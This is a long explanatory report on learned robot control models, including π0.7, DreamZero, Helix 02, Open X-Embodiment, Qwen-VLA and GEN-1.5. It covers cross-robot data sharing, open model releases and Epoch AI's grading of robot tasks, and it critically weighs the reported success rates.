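Physical Intelligence's own account, *π0.7* (2026), describes a robot that was first told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it with spoken steps such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". After several coached attempts, the developers used the instructions to train a second model to choose the next step based on the scene. With this model in place of the coach, the robot loaded the fryer by itself. Across five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with the model as with a human coach.

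Two press reports describe success rates rising from 5% to 95% with better instructions, but they differ on what changed. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) compares no instructions with human guidance. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, attributes the increase in an early test to half an hour of rewording. The figures therefore show mainly that the result depended heavily on how people phrased the request.

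Coaching doesn't fit neatly into the five grades. The attempt with a single instruction was a grade 5 test, and the robot failed it. With coaching, a person planned the task and the robot supplied the movements. The automatic version needed training data for the task, as at grade 3, but the data were sentences instead of recorded arm movements. A person can talk a robot through a job without any skill at remote control.

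Physical Intelligence searched its training data for the source of the ability. It found two recordings of a robot handling an air fryer's basket in a home, plus some footage from DROID, a public collection of recordings of a Franka robot arm. The company says these look quite different from its test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. In the DROID footage, the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. Apart from the object, that is nearly the same task as the test, so π0.7 may have been recalling a similar example instead of combining separate skills.

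Ai and colleagues concede that their data is too large and varied for them to determine which tasks are truly new, and that the model may succeed mainly by "remixing" what it has learned elsewhere. But they argue that remixing is the essence of this kind of generalisation. They add that, in practice, a user who can ask the robot to do a task doesn't need to collect data for it, whether or not each part of the behaviour is new.

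This answer is useful to someone who wants to cook a potato, but less useful for predicting what the robot will do next, because remixing can mean two things. A limited set of recordings could cover a huge number of chores if the model can join familiar steps in any order, but developers will have to record almost everything if it needs a recording of nearly the same chore. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, told TechCrunch that once a model starts to remix, its abilities grow "more than linearly with the amount of data". The paper's experiments do not measure how abilities grow with data.

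A direct test would be to retrain the model without any air fryer recordings and repeat the task. In the paper's closest experiment, removing the most varied 20% of the robot data hurt performance on short new tasks much more than removing a random 20%. Variety clearly helps, but this could be because it teaches skills that combine well or because it makes the training data more likely to include a close match to the new task. The model's failure without coaching is some evidence against pure recall, since a model that had memorised the DROID example should have been able to do the steps in order. The shirt test is more convincing evidence of transfer, because the company knows which of its robots it used to record folding.

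### Predicting video and movement together

DreamZero, which Nvidia published in February 2026, starts from a model that generates video instead of one that describes pictures. Ye and colleagues argue that VLAs learn from still images what a shoelace is, but not how it moves when somebody pulls it. A video model is trained on footage of many things being pulled, poured and folded.

DreamZero predicts the next 1.6 seconds of camera video and the movements that go with it. In simplified form, the probability of both together is

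P(video, movements) = P(video) × P(movements, given the video)

where everything also depends on the instruction, the joint positions and what the robot has seen so far. The first factor amounts to imagining the task going well, and much of it comes from the 14-billion-parameter video model that Nvidia started with. The second asks which movements would produce that video, and this is the main thing DreamZero has to learn from robots. A single network does both. After the robot has moved, real camera pictures replace the imagined ones, so errors in the video do not build up from one prediction to the next.

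To train DreamZero, Nvidia collected about 500 hours of recordings with a two-armed AgiBot G1 robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices, favouring variety over repetition. It trained a second version on the DROID recordings of the Franka arm. Nvidia compared DreamZero with two VLAs, its own GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's older π0.5, after training both on the same recordings. The "unseen" tasks included untying shoelaces, ironing and taking a hat off a mannequin.

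| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks in new places: average progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, unseen tasks: average progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, unseen tasks: average progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka, unseen tasks: complete success | 22.5% | 12.5% |

Progress scores give credit for partly finished tasks, and the VLAs got some of their credit by reaching for an object regardless of the instruction. Complete success is a more useful measure for a customer. On unseen tasks with the Franka arm, DreamZero succeeded completely in 9 of 40 attempts, compared with 5 for GR00T N1.6 and 3 for π0.5. Even an unseen task could be fairly close to the training data, since folding socks counted as unseen even if the robot had practised folding shirts.

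Most of DreamZero's failures began in the video it generated. When the video showed the wrong action, the robot carried it out. Ye and colleagues conclude that better video models should directly produce better robots, and their larger model did score 50% on simple tasks, compared with 21% for one with 5 billion parameters. Zhen, Gao and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Action Images*, pointing out that a model can generate a convincing video and still fail to determine how the arm should move.

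Their own solution draws the movement into the video as coloured spots that track the robot's hand, so the video model handles only pictures. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects, it succeeded in 10% to 45% of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 0% to 5% for π0.5. The comparison is probably unfair to π0.5, because each model had to plan the whole movement from the first pictures, while VLAs such as π0.5 normally correct their movements as they go.

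Video may also be an easier way to add new skills. Nvidia trained DreamZero further on 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unseen tasks, with no record of forces or joint angles. Average progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The margins of error are about 8 and 10 points, so part of this gain could be luck. If it holds up, it would be valuable, because there is far more video of people than of robots.

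The main drawback is the amount of computing required. The first version of DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. Nvidia reduced this to 0.15 seconds, largely by cutting the number of noise-removing steps from sixteen to one, but the model then needed two of the company's most powerful data-centre processors. It could update its plan about seven times a second, while current VLAs can do so more than 20 times a second on an ordinary graphics card. Its memory also covers only about six seconds, and it has trouble with tasks that require sub-centimetre precision, such as putting a key in a lock.

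Nobody has published a direct comparison of DreamZero and π0.7, and their scores come from different tasks. In Nvidia's experiments, VLAs with no earlier robot training learned almost nothing from the varied recordings. π0.7 shows that a VLA can learn from very mixed data if there is enough of it and the labels are good. But π0.7 also uses part of the video approach, since its subgoal images are a few generated frames of the future. When Ai and colleagues had it move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of what its data showed, those images were critical to its success.

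### How much hand-written control code remains

π0.7 replaces the program for each task but still relies on conventional control code. Its output is a series of target positions for the joints, and a simple controller turns these into motor commands. This controller pushes a joint harder the further it is from its target, and slows it down as it speeds up. If the prompt requests hand positions instead of joint angles, another standard routine calculates the angles. Engineers wrote this kind of code long before VLAs existed, and it works the same way for a cucumber and a shirt.

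Standing robots need extra software for balance, because lifting a plate shifts their weight and taking a step changes what they can reach. Engineers have usually written separate controllers for walking and handling, so the robot stops and steadies itself between the two. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, reports that a neural network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ for controlling the whole body.

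Helix 02 has three layers. The top layer interprets the scene and the instruction, and sets goals. The middle one turns camera images, touch and joint positions into targets for every joint, 200 times a second. The bottom one, a small network with 10 million parameters, keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. This network learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement and from practice in over 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel.

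In Figure's demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 actions and no human help. When its hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip. Figure gives no success rate, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company also didn't disclose how many attempts the video took. The article adds that the dishes were plastic and that it is unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen. The video is evidence that learned balance can work for four minutes, but it doesn't show that the network is as dependable as the code it replaced.

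The line count also covers only one part of the software. Figure does not claim to have removed the code that runs each motor, reads the sensors or stops the robot in an emergency. Some of the engineering has moved from the robot to the training process, where people still have to build the simulator and adapt human movements to the robot's body. Replacing the balance code makes the robot smoother and perhaps easier to improve, but it does little to free the robot from task-specific programming, because the old code was not written for any particular chore either.

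## Sharing data and trained models across different robots

Learned control models such as π0.7 depend on recordings of robots at work, which are much scarcer than the text that language models learn from. People had filled the web with text before anyone trained a model on it, but nobody had a similar reason to record the movements of a robot arm. The web also has plenty of video of people pouring tea, but none of it contains the commands that would make a particular robot arm pour. Someone usually has to steer the robot by remote control to record those commands. Physical Intelligence's openly released models learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot data, which is only a little over a year of one robot working day and night.

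Each laboratory's recordings also tend to cover only one kind of robot, one room or a few tasks. Pooling them could help if a robot that has only opened drawers can use another robot's recordings to learn to pour. It could also make a model worse, because two robots may need different commands to make the same movement, and a model trained on both could confuse the commands.

### One format for 22 kinds of robot

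The best-known attempt to pool robot data is *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration of 21 institutions including Google DeepMind. It combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged ones. A language model counted 527 skills in the written instructions. Most were forms of picking something up and putting it down, so the collection is less varied than one might expect from that number.

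The laboratories had used different cameras and control methods. To train one model on all the data, the researchers chose a single camera view from each dataset and resized the pictures. They converted every movement into seven numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for the opening of the gripper. They scaled each dataset's numbers and sorted each value into one of 256 bins, so that a model could output movements much as it outputs words.

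This gave the data a common format, but the same seven numbers could specify where to move one robot's hand and how fast to move another's. "Forward" could also point in different directions on different robots. The models received only pictures and an instruction, so they had to infer from the pictures which robot they were controlling.

O'Neill and colleagues trained two existing Google models on pooled data from nine robot arms. The resulting RT-X models were RT-1-X, with 35 million parameters, and RT-2-X, with 55 billion. They tested RT-1-X on five robots that had little data of their own. It beat the original laboratories' methods on four of the five, and its average success rate was 1.5 times theirs.

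The results were worse for robots that already had plenty of data:

| Robot and place of test | RT-1, trained on that robot's data only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

The small model got worse in all three tests, probably because it had too few parameters to absorb such varied data. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the large model, RT-2-X, did better than single-robot training, but their figures show this in only one of the three tests. RT-2-X had also learned from images and text on the web, so pooling robot data may not explain even that gain.

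Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Google's robot attempted tasks that were absent from its own data but present in recordings of the WidowX, a different arm. RT-2, whose only robot data came from the Google robot, succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 75.8% for RT-2-X. The two models had the same size and web training. When the researchers retrained RT-2-X without the WidowX recordings, its success rate fell to 42.8%, so about two thirds of the gain came from the WidowX data.

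Pooling data from different robots made no difference to how well Google's robot handled unfamiliar objects and backgrounds (62% before and 61% after), which suggests that this ability came mainly from the web data. Other robots' recordings were useful mostly to a model that could already recognise what was in the picture. A 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2-X with web training succeeded 44.4% of the time at skills borrowed from those recordings, but the same version without web training failed at all of them.

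O'Neill and colleagues tested only robots that appeared in the training data, and they could not offer a rule for predicting when one robot's data would help another.

### Describing a robot's body in words

In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-VLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model that receives a written description of the robot it controls before every instruction. The description might read "The robot is Mobile ALOHA with dual arms. The control frequency is 50 Hz", followed by the number of movements to predict and the task. It also mentions a movable waist or wheeled base if the robot has one. The description identifies which robot's commands to use, whereas RT-X has to infer this from the pictures.

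Robots also need different quantities of numbers. A single arm with a gripper may need 7 for each step, two arms 14, and a pair of human hands, which the model also learns from, 32. The model therefore outputs a row of fixed length. Suppose the row has 32 places. The single arm uses the first 7, and zeros fill the other 25. This is called padding. A second row, the mask, marks which places are real, and training ignores the rest. If *c* is the number of real places and *e*ₖ is the average squared error in place *k*, training reduces

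(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*_c) / *c*

Without the mask, 25 of the 32 errors for the single arm would come from predicting zeros, and the network could improve its score just by predicting those zeros more accurately.

Robots of different sizes move by different amounts, so the Qwen team also scales each dataset's movements to the range from −1 to 1:

scaled value = 2 × (*a* − low) / (high − low) − 1

Here *a* is the recorded value, and "low" and "high" are limits that leave out the most extreme 1% of values at each end. If a small arm usually moves its hand between −2 and +2 centimetres per step, a movement of 1 centimetre becomes 2 × 3/4 − 1 = 0.5. For a large arm that moves between −10 and +10 centimetres, a movement of 5 centimetres also becomes 0.5. The model can learn that both are medium-sized movements to the right, and each robot's software converts the 0.5 back into centimetres.

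Many developers also give a model the angles of the robot's joints. The Qwen team found that this raised the success rate by at most 1.3 percentage points on a two-arm test, and left the angles out because they tie a model more closely to one robot body.

About three quarters of the training data came from robots handling objects, including more than 10,000 hours of public recordings. The rest included navigation, simulated tasks, images with text, and video of people's hands. The model represents a person as another two-armed robot, with six numbers for each wrist's movement and ten for each hand's shape.

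The team tested whether combining data from different robots hurts performance by training one model on data for a WidowX arm and a simulated humanoid, then comparing it with a separate model for each. With the arm, the shared model succeeded 63.0% of the time and the arm's own model 62.8%. With the humanoid, the shared model succeeded 53.2% of the time and the humanoid's own model 53.4%. Sharing data therefore made almost no difference to either robot. This fits the RT-X results, where pooling data helped most when a robot had little data of its own or had not been trained on the skill.

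The benefit of broad training was much clearer on ALOHA, a real robot with two arms. The team fine-tuned the model on recordings from that robot, both with and without the broad training first. Broad training raised average success from 48.5% to 83.6% on familiar tasks, and from 36.2% to 76.9% when colours, objects, positions, backgrounds or instructions were new. Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 reached 71.6% and 41.5% respectively, though it was better at folding towels. However, the broad training included ALOHA recordings, human video and web images, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from other robots' data.

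The Qwen team argues that a user can move the model to another robot by changing the description of the robot. The WidowX and ALOHA were in the training data, so success with them doesn't show that a description is enough for an unfamiliar body. Google DeepMind adapted a Gemini Robotics model to each of two other bodies, a pair of Franka arms and a humanoid called Apollo, before using it to control them. π0.7 folded shirts with industrial arms without any folding data from them, but it had trained on data from those arms doing other jobs. Current methods are good at moving a skill between known robots, but there is much less evidence that they can control a new robot without any data from it.

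### LeRobot, openpi and GR00T

Robot builders can now download much of this work. LeRobot, a free library from the company Hugging Face, provides training code, ready-made models and a common way to control different robots. Hugging Face says it covers machines from the SO-100, a low-cost arm, to humanoids. Programs use the same few commands for each robot, such as those to connect and to send a movement. LeRobot's standard data format stores a robot's readings in tables and its camera pictures as video or images. Users can share these files on the company's website, the Hugging Face Hub.

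*LeRobot* (2026), the paper that describes the library, links to building guides for several arms, so a student can assemble an arm, record a task and train a model with public designs and free code. The version released in July added models for judging whether a robot has succeeded and a tool for turning its failures into training data, according to Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026).

According to Star History, LeRobot had about 28,600 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, on 1 November 2026, and programmers had made about 6,000 copies to work on. These figures measure interest, since a star takes one click and doesn't require a robot.

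AI World's *From the bottom to the top* (2025) counted 1,145 shared robotics datasets on the Hugging Face Hub in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025. In December 2026, Hugging Face reported that the number had grown 15-fold over the past year. Robotics is now the second most popular type of dataset on the Hub, behind text generation (UA.News, *Robotics data ranks second on Hugging Face*). Thousands of people upload recordings from their own robots.

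Many of these datasets may be small, and the most popular ones come from large organisations. In the 30 days before the report, a collection from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot and another from Peking University were each downloaded more than 900,000 times, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Hugging Face 开源生态报告*. Zhang (2026) reports in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* that a government-backed centre in Beijing counts more than 20 million downloads of its dataset RoboMIND, twice as many as a month earlier. RoboMIND has about 300,000 recordings of two-armed robots. There are far fewer than 20 million robot developers, so some users or automated programs probably downloaded it many times.

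Some companies share trained models as well as data. Physical Intelligence has released the code and weights of three of its older models, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, in openpi. Weights are a network's parameter values after training, and anyone who has them can run the model or train it further. Physical Intelligence found that 1 to 20 hours of recordings were enough to fine-tune π0 for a variety of tasks. It called the release an experiment, because it had developed π0 for its own robots and could not promise that the model would work on others. Nvidia offers GR00T, an open VLA for humanoids, and in July 2026 it added version 1.7 to LeRobot, along with software for controlling robots remotely.

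With these tools, a small team can start from a model trained on thousands of hours of grasping. But a robot that needs 20 hours of recordings for each new job is still at grade 3 on the scale of freedom from task-specific programming.

### Folding laundry and packing orders with a shared model

Physical Intelligence wants such models to become a standard part of every robot. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) compares robotics with software that uses language. A developer building an app that understands text can pay to use an existing language model and work only on the app, while a robotics company has to build controllers, collect data and train models itself before it can start on the job its customers want done. Physical Intelligence argues that a ready-made "physical intelligence layer" would make many more robot products affordable.

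Its evidence comes from two partners that use its models for very different jobs. Weave Robotics has robots folding laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Both companies fine-tuned the models for their own work and have people who take over by remote control when a robot has trouble.

Weave compared two fine-tuned versions of the model π0.6. Physical Intelligence had included Weave's recordings in the broad early training of only one. That version had 42% fewer missed grasps per load of laundry, counting only cases where the robot missed at least twice in a row, and needed 50% fewer human interventions. Adding Ultra's recordings to the early training similarly let Ultra's robots pack more items per hour.

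These results show that a customer gains when the shared model has already trained on that customer's data, but not whether other customers gain too, which matters more for a common layer. Physical Intelligence could test this by adding Weave's laundry recordings to the model and measuring whether Ultra's packing improved. The accounts also come from business partners on Physical Intelligence's own website, and Weave doesn't say how many loads it compared.

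Ultra's robot packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of working time, as in one of Weave's charts, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could then look after many robots, as long as they didn't all need help at once. Such a robot could be useful in a warehouse, but it falls far short of the six months between mistakes that Moravec thought customers would require.

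### Access over the internet

Physical Intelligence opened a test version of its fine-tuning service, the Pi API, on 13 October 2026. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another. Physical Intelligence says customers upload recordings, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and run it over the internet. The robot sends its camera images and receives a list of movements.

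Another robotics company, Generalist, announced a similar service on the same day. *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*, published by Understanding Robots, predicts that such services will let new companies specialise, because they would no longer have to develop the robot, the model and the product together. Physical Intelligence's early partners have used its models to scoop dirt with a wheel loader, harvest strawberries and help feed cows.

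The variety of robots also makes a robot model harder to sell this way than a language model. The data for an unusual job may exist only at the company that wants to automate it, so most customers need fine-tuning. Applicants to the waiting list for the Pi API are asked how many hours of remote-control recordings they have. Dream Labs offers a model that needs no fine-tuning, but only for robots with two arms on a fixed base.

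Unreliable connections are another problem. π0.7 computes about one second of movement at a time, so a robot that loses contact acts on old images for up to about a second and then has no new movements to carry out. Physical Intelligence says most of its partners' applications ran over the internet, but some had connection trouble. Sunday Robotics moved its software from remote servers onto its household robot because customers' Wi-Fi had become less reliable than the model.

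Running the model on the robot solves this, but it puts the weights inside a machine that somebody else built, where a competitor could copy them. Google has kept its best robot models behind a waiting list for more than a year, and Physical Intelligence doesn't yet charge its partners, so there is no evidence of how much customers would pay.

### How a shared model differs from middleware

A shared model and middleware such as ROS 2 both spare a robot company from building everything itself, but they save different work.

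| | ROS 2 | Shared robot model |
|---|---|---|
| What it standardises | Message formats and the exchange of data between programs | The format of training data, and part of the skill itself |
| What a new robot needs | Drivers and a description file | Recordings of the robot at work |
| Who controls it | An open-source project, and anyone who keeps a copy | The model's developer, and users if the weights are open |
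| How an improvement spreads | Owners install new code | The developer retrains the model, and customers may have to repeat their fine-tuning |
| How engineers find a fault | They replay messages and check the code | They run many trials and compare training data |

Unlike ROS 2, a model trained on data from many robots can produce a good grasp, but its developers can't say exactly what it has learned or guarantee that it will work on a different robot arm.

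The difference in control matters most when a supplier changes its plans. If a robot maker disliked the direction Open Robotics took with ROS 2, it could keep its own copy of the code and continue to develop it. A customer of the Pi API has no copy of the model and would have to find another model if the service closed. Open weights give a company partial control. It can keep running and fine-tuning π0 indefinitely, but it would need thousands of hours of recordings to train a similar model from scratch.

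Open models still depend on the website that hosts them. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face, which hosts LeRobot, for $12.9 billion, as Hale (2026) reports in *The planets aligned*. The purchase is expected to be complete in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia makes the chips on which many developers train robot models, and its own model, GR00T, competes with others in LeRobot. The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would let Nvidia control an important distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Users could move LeRobot's code and data elsewhere, but it would be harder to get everyone to look for them in the same new place.

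Unlike ROS 2, a model can improve through ordinary use. When Weave's robot drops a shirt and a person corrects it, the recording can help train the next version of the model without anyone having to write code. Understanding Robots suggests that a company with many customers could build up a "data moat", a collection of experience that rivals can't match. This would give customers a better model but also make it harder for them to leave.

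Faults are harder to trace in a model than in software like ROS 2. When an update to ROS 2's Zenoh connection changed the message format, old and new versions stopped communicating, which is easy to notice. A model might become slightly worse at gripping thin glass. That weakness could carry over into every customer's fine-tuned version, and each customer might see too few broken glasses to suspect the model. Retraining can also fix one problem and cause another, as happened when the small RT-X model got worse at controlling Google's robot.

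Robots that use shared models still need middleware to collect images, pass movements to the motors and stop the robot safely if the connection fails. Google DeepMind, for example, relies on separate low-level controllers, built for safety, to carry out the movements its model outputs. LeRobot includes its own software for communicating with motors, so a hobbyist with a small arm can do without ROS. A warehouse robot with laser scanners, a map and a wheeled base has more parts to connect, so its maker needs either ROS 2 or a private equivalent.

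Shared models are stronger evidence for the infrastructure claim than middleware is, because they can transfer some of the ability to grasp and fold. However, the clearest benefits so far have been for robots whose own data was in the shared pool, so a company with an unusual robot still has to do much of the work itself.

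## How much robots now do without task-specific training

People recorded about 130,000 demonstrations to train Google's RT-1 on 744 tasks, or roughly 175 per task, according to *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, some robots can attempt a new task after one example lasting a few seconds. They succeed much less often than robots with an hour of training on the task, and most of the tasks they learn this way are single short actions, such as opening a jar. A claim that a robot needs no task-specific training is therefore of little use without the robot's success rate and a description of what was new to it.

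### Learning from one short example

The company Generalist released its model GEN-1.5 in August 2026. The model has a 30-second memory, which normally holds the latest video, joint readings and other sensor data. To teach it a task, a person does the task once with a pair of handheld grippers that record pictures and movements. The user puts this recording, which lasts 3 to 12 seconds, into the model's memory, and the robot's current sensor data fills the rest. The model then produces movements that fit the whole sequence, so it tends to do the same task with the objects in front of the robot. Its parameters don't change. A language model does something similar when a prompt contains one question with its answer, followed by a second question.

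Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks, including opening jars, handling zippers and taking money out of a wallet. Generalist did not train the model to learn from examples in its memory. It trained GEN-1.5 for more than eight months on recordings of activities in homes, warehouses and factories. One of its guesses about why the model can learn from examples is that physical work is repetitive. A model that has processed a video of someone folding twenty towels may have learned to detect a cycle and continue it.

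A little task-specific training helps a lot. In each training step, a computer measures the model's errors on a batch of examples and slightly adjusts its parameters. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps to learn a task. GEN-1.5 reached an 83% success rate after ten steps on five minutes of recordings (about 50 demonstrations) per task. After a single step on one minute of recordings, it succeeded 66.5% of the time on a task held out from training. Ten steps change the parameters by less than 0.15%, and Generalist compares the process to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

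These results are hard to interpret because some of the ten tasks may have been familiar, like π0.7's air fryer. Generalist did not deliberately add the tasks to the training data, but it did not remove similar ones either. A test with a dustpan is better evidence of transfer, though it is a single example chosen by the company. After five minutes of recordings in which people swept a block into a bowl with a brush, Generalist gave the robot a dustpan instead of the brush. The robot lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched almost 1.9 million scenes from the training data and found nothing that closely resembled this.

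Most household jobs consist of several such actions. Suppose a robot has to open a jar, unzip a pouch, take out a coin, drop it into the jar and close the lid. If each action succeeds at GEN-1.5's average rate and the failures are independent, the chance of completing all five is

0.59⁵ ≈ 0.07 with one demonstration of each action, and 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.39 after ten training steps.

GEN-1.5 sometimes recovers from its own mistakes, which would improve these odds. Generalist also put two demonstrations into the memory together, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did both tasks in order and added the movements in between, which neither demonstration contained. But Generalist gives no success rate for the pair, and says that skills learned this way are more brittle than those from fine-tuning. Five demonstrations of 12 seconds each would not fit in the memory.

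### What more preparation buys

GEN-1, Generalist's previous model, had an average success rate of 99% after fine-tuning on about an hour of robot recordings for each task, the company reported in April 2026. The older GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a version with no earlier training averaged 19%. These averages match the results for the three tasks with published comparisons: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist says some other tasks did not reach 99%.

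If each action succeeds 99% of the time, five in a row would succeed about 95% of the time, so the hour of recording makes a great difference. GEN-1's broad training used half a million hours of data from devices worn by people and no robot data, so the model also had to learn from that hour how to control a robot at all.

Dreczkowski and colleagues, at Imperial College London, taught a robot 1,000 tasks without training a large control network. Their system stores one demonstration of each task. When someone asks the robot to open a bottle, the system first uses the words to find its demonstrations of opening bottles. It then compares 3D shapes to find the stored bottle that best matches the one on the table. It uses the difference in position between the two bottles to calculate where the hand should start, then moves the hand there and replays the recorded movement.

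The demonstrations for the 1,000 tasks took 17 hours, about a minute per task. The robot succeeded 78.25% of the time over two trials of each task, and 68% of the time on 100 further tasks with new objects. The figure of 1,000 overstates the robot's versatility, because opening two different bottles counts as two tasks. The researchers counted 534 distinct motions.

Replaying a recording works well for wiping, stirring and placing, where a small error rarely matters, but the robot cannot correct a movement once it has started. It often failed to insert plugs, which must be positioned to within about a millimetre, and had trouble with cloth, which behaves differently each time. It sometimes overlooked a kettle's small spout and approached from the wrong side. In a smaller experiment, the system did better with three demonstrations per task than neural networks did with 50. But the network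 trained on whole movements was still improving quickly at 50, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake their method with enough data.

A robot can also practise after the demonstration. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, tested Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on ten long tasks in simulation. Without a demonstration, π0.5 never succeeded. Fine-tuning on one demonstration per task raised the average success rate to 33.5%. The robot now went to the right objects in the right order but often fumbled the grasp. The researchers then let it practise, with feedback only on whether it had finished the task. A small second network learned to correct π0.5's proposed movements, and success rose to 91.2%.

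A repeat of the experiment on a real two-armed robot used two tasks, one of which was to put a knife and a toy-sized donut on a plate. About six hours of practice raised the average success rate from 33.5% to 73.5%. The learned skills were narrow. In five of the simulated tasks, success fell from 88.7% to zero when two objects swapped places, although changes of colour made little difference.

| System | Preparation for each new task | Average success | Number of tasks |
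|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration of 3–12 seconds | 59% | 10 |
| GEN-1.5 | 5 minutes of recordings, ten training steps | 83% | 10 |
| GEN-1 | About an hour of robot recordings | 99% | 3 |
| Dreczkowski and colleagues | One demonstration | 78% | 1,000 |
| Kowshik and colleagues, real robot | One demonstration and about 6 hours of practice | 73.5% | 2 |

The tasks in the table differ too much to rank the methods. But the results show that a person now needs to spend only minutes or seconds teaching a robot a simple task, if the user can accept a failure rate of about one in four.

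### Fourteen tasks graded by Epoch AI

In March 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, graded robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, it assessed the best robot of any kind on reliability, speed, cost and transfer. It left out robots that follow a fixed script or depend on remote control.

| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In production | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |
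| In pilots | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

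Three of the four tasks in the top two grades are navigation tasks. The other eleven tasks all involve handling objects, and only one of them, warehouse picking, had reached production. Handling requires more precision, since a ten-centimetre error can be harmless when a robot crosses a room but makes its hand miss a glass. Warehouse picking works because the company can arrange the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, moves items between storage compartments in an area without people, and calls for help with the few it can't move.

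The lower grades include some impressive videos. Physical Intelligence's robot can unlock a door with a key, but nobody has shown it opening a different lock. Figure's humanoid loads plates and glasses into a dishwasher but not small cutlery. The closest attempt at assembling furniture was by a robot in Berkeley that held planks in position while a person drove all the screws. No general-purpose robot has made pasta or a salad.

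Epoch AI concluded that transfer is the main bottleneck. Most of the robots had been fine-tuned on one task in one setting, and few developers had tested them on anything else. This is tolerable in a factory, which can use the same hour of recordings for a million identical boxes. A household with fifty chores would need fifty hours of recordings at the same rate, and some might become useless if the owner replaced an object, such as a pan. Speed matters less. Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people, but a slow robot can work 20 hours a day or fold the laundry while its owner is out.

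Among household tasks, laundry and tidying had the best evidence of transfer. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and its π0.5 tidied bedrooms it had not been trained in, though it often needed more than one attempt. DYNA Robotics had folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, but Epoch AI still rated laundry at the laboratory level because towels are much more uniform than a family's clothes.

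Later results justify raising that grade. Weave's laundromat robots fit Epoch AI's definition of a pilot. π0.7's success at folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot also suggests that folding transfers better than most skills.

The case for raising the grade for cooking is weaker. Epoch AI's version of the task requires a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations. GEN-1.5 can learn a single action from one demonstration, but a recipe is much more complex. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot that makes pour-over coffee in about four minutes. An added network that used information about the previous attempt helped the robot recover from mistakes with the paper filter. At one step it recovered in 94 of 100 trials, compared with 14 without the network. This is useful progress on long tasks, but the robot was trained specifically for this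 one.

### Comparing robots under the same conditions

Epoch AI had to rely largely on demonstrations by companies that chose their own tasks. In a controlled test, different models attempt the same tasks under the same rules, so the results show more clearly what broad training contributes and where it stops helping.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute, 2025) reports one of the largest comparisons of a broadly trained model, fine-tuned for each task, with models trained only on a single task. According to Epoch AI, the comparison took 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, and the broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. This is strong evidence that broad training helps, but it does not show that a robot can do without task data, because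 the broadly trained model was fine-tuned on data for every task.

#### LIBERO-PRO and MESA

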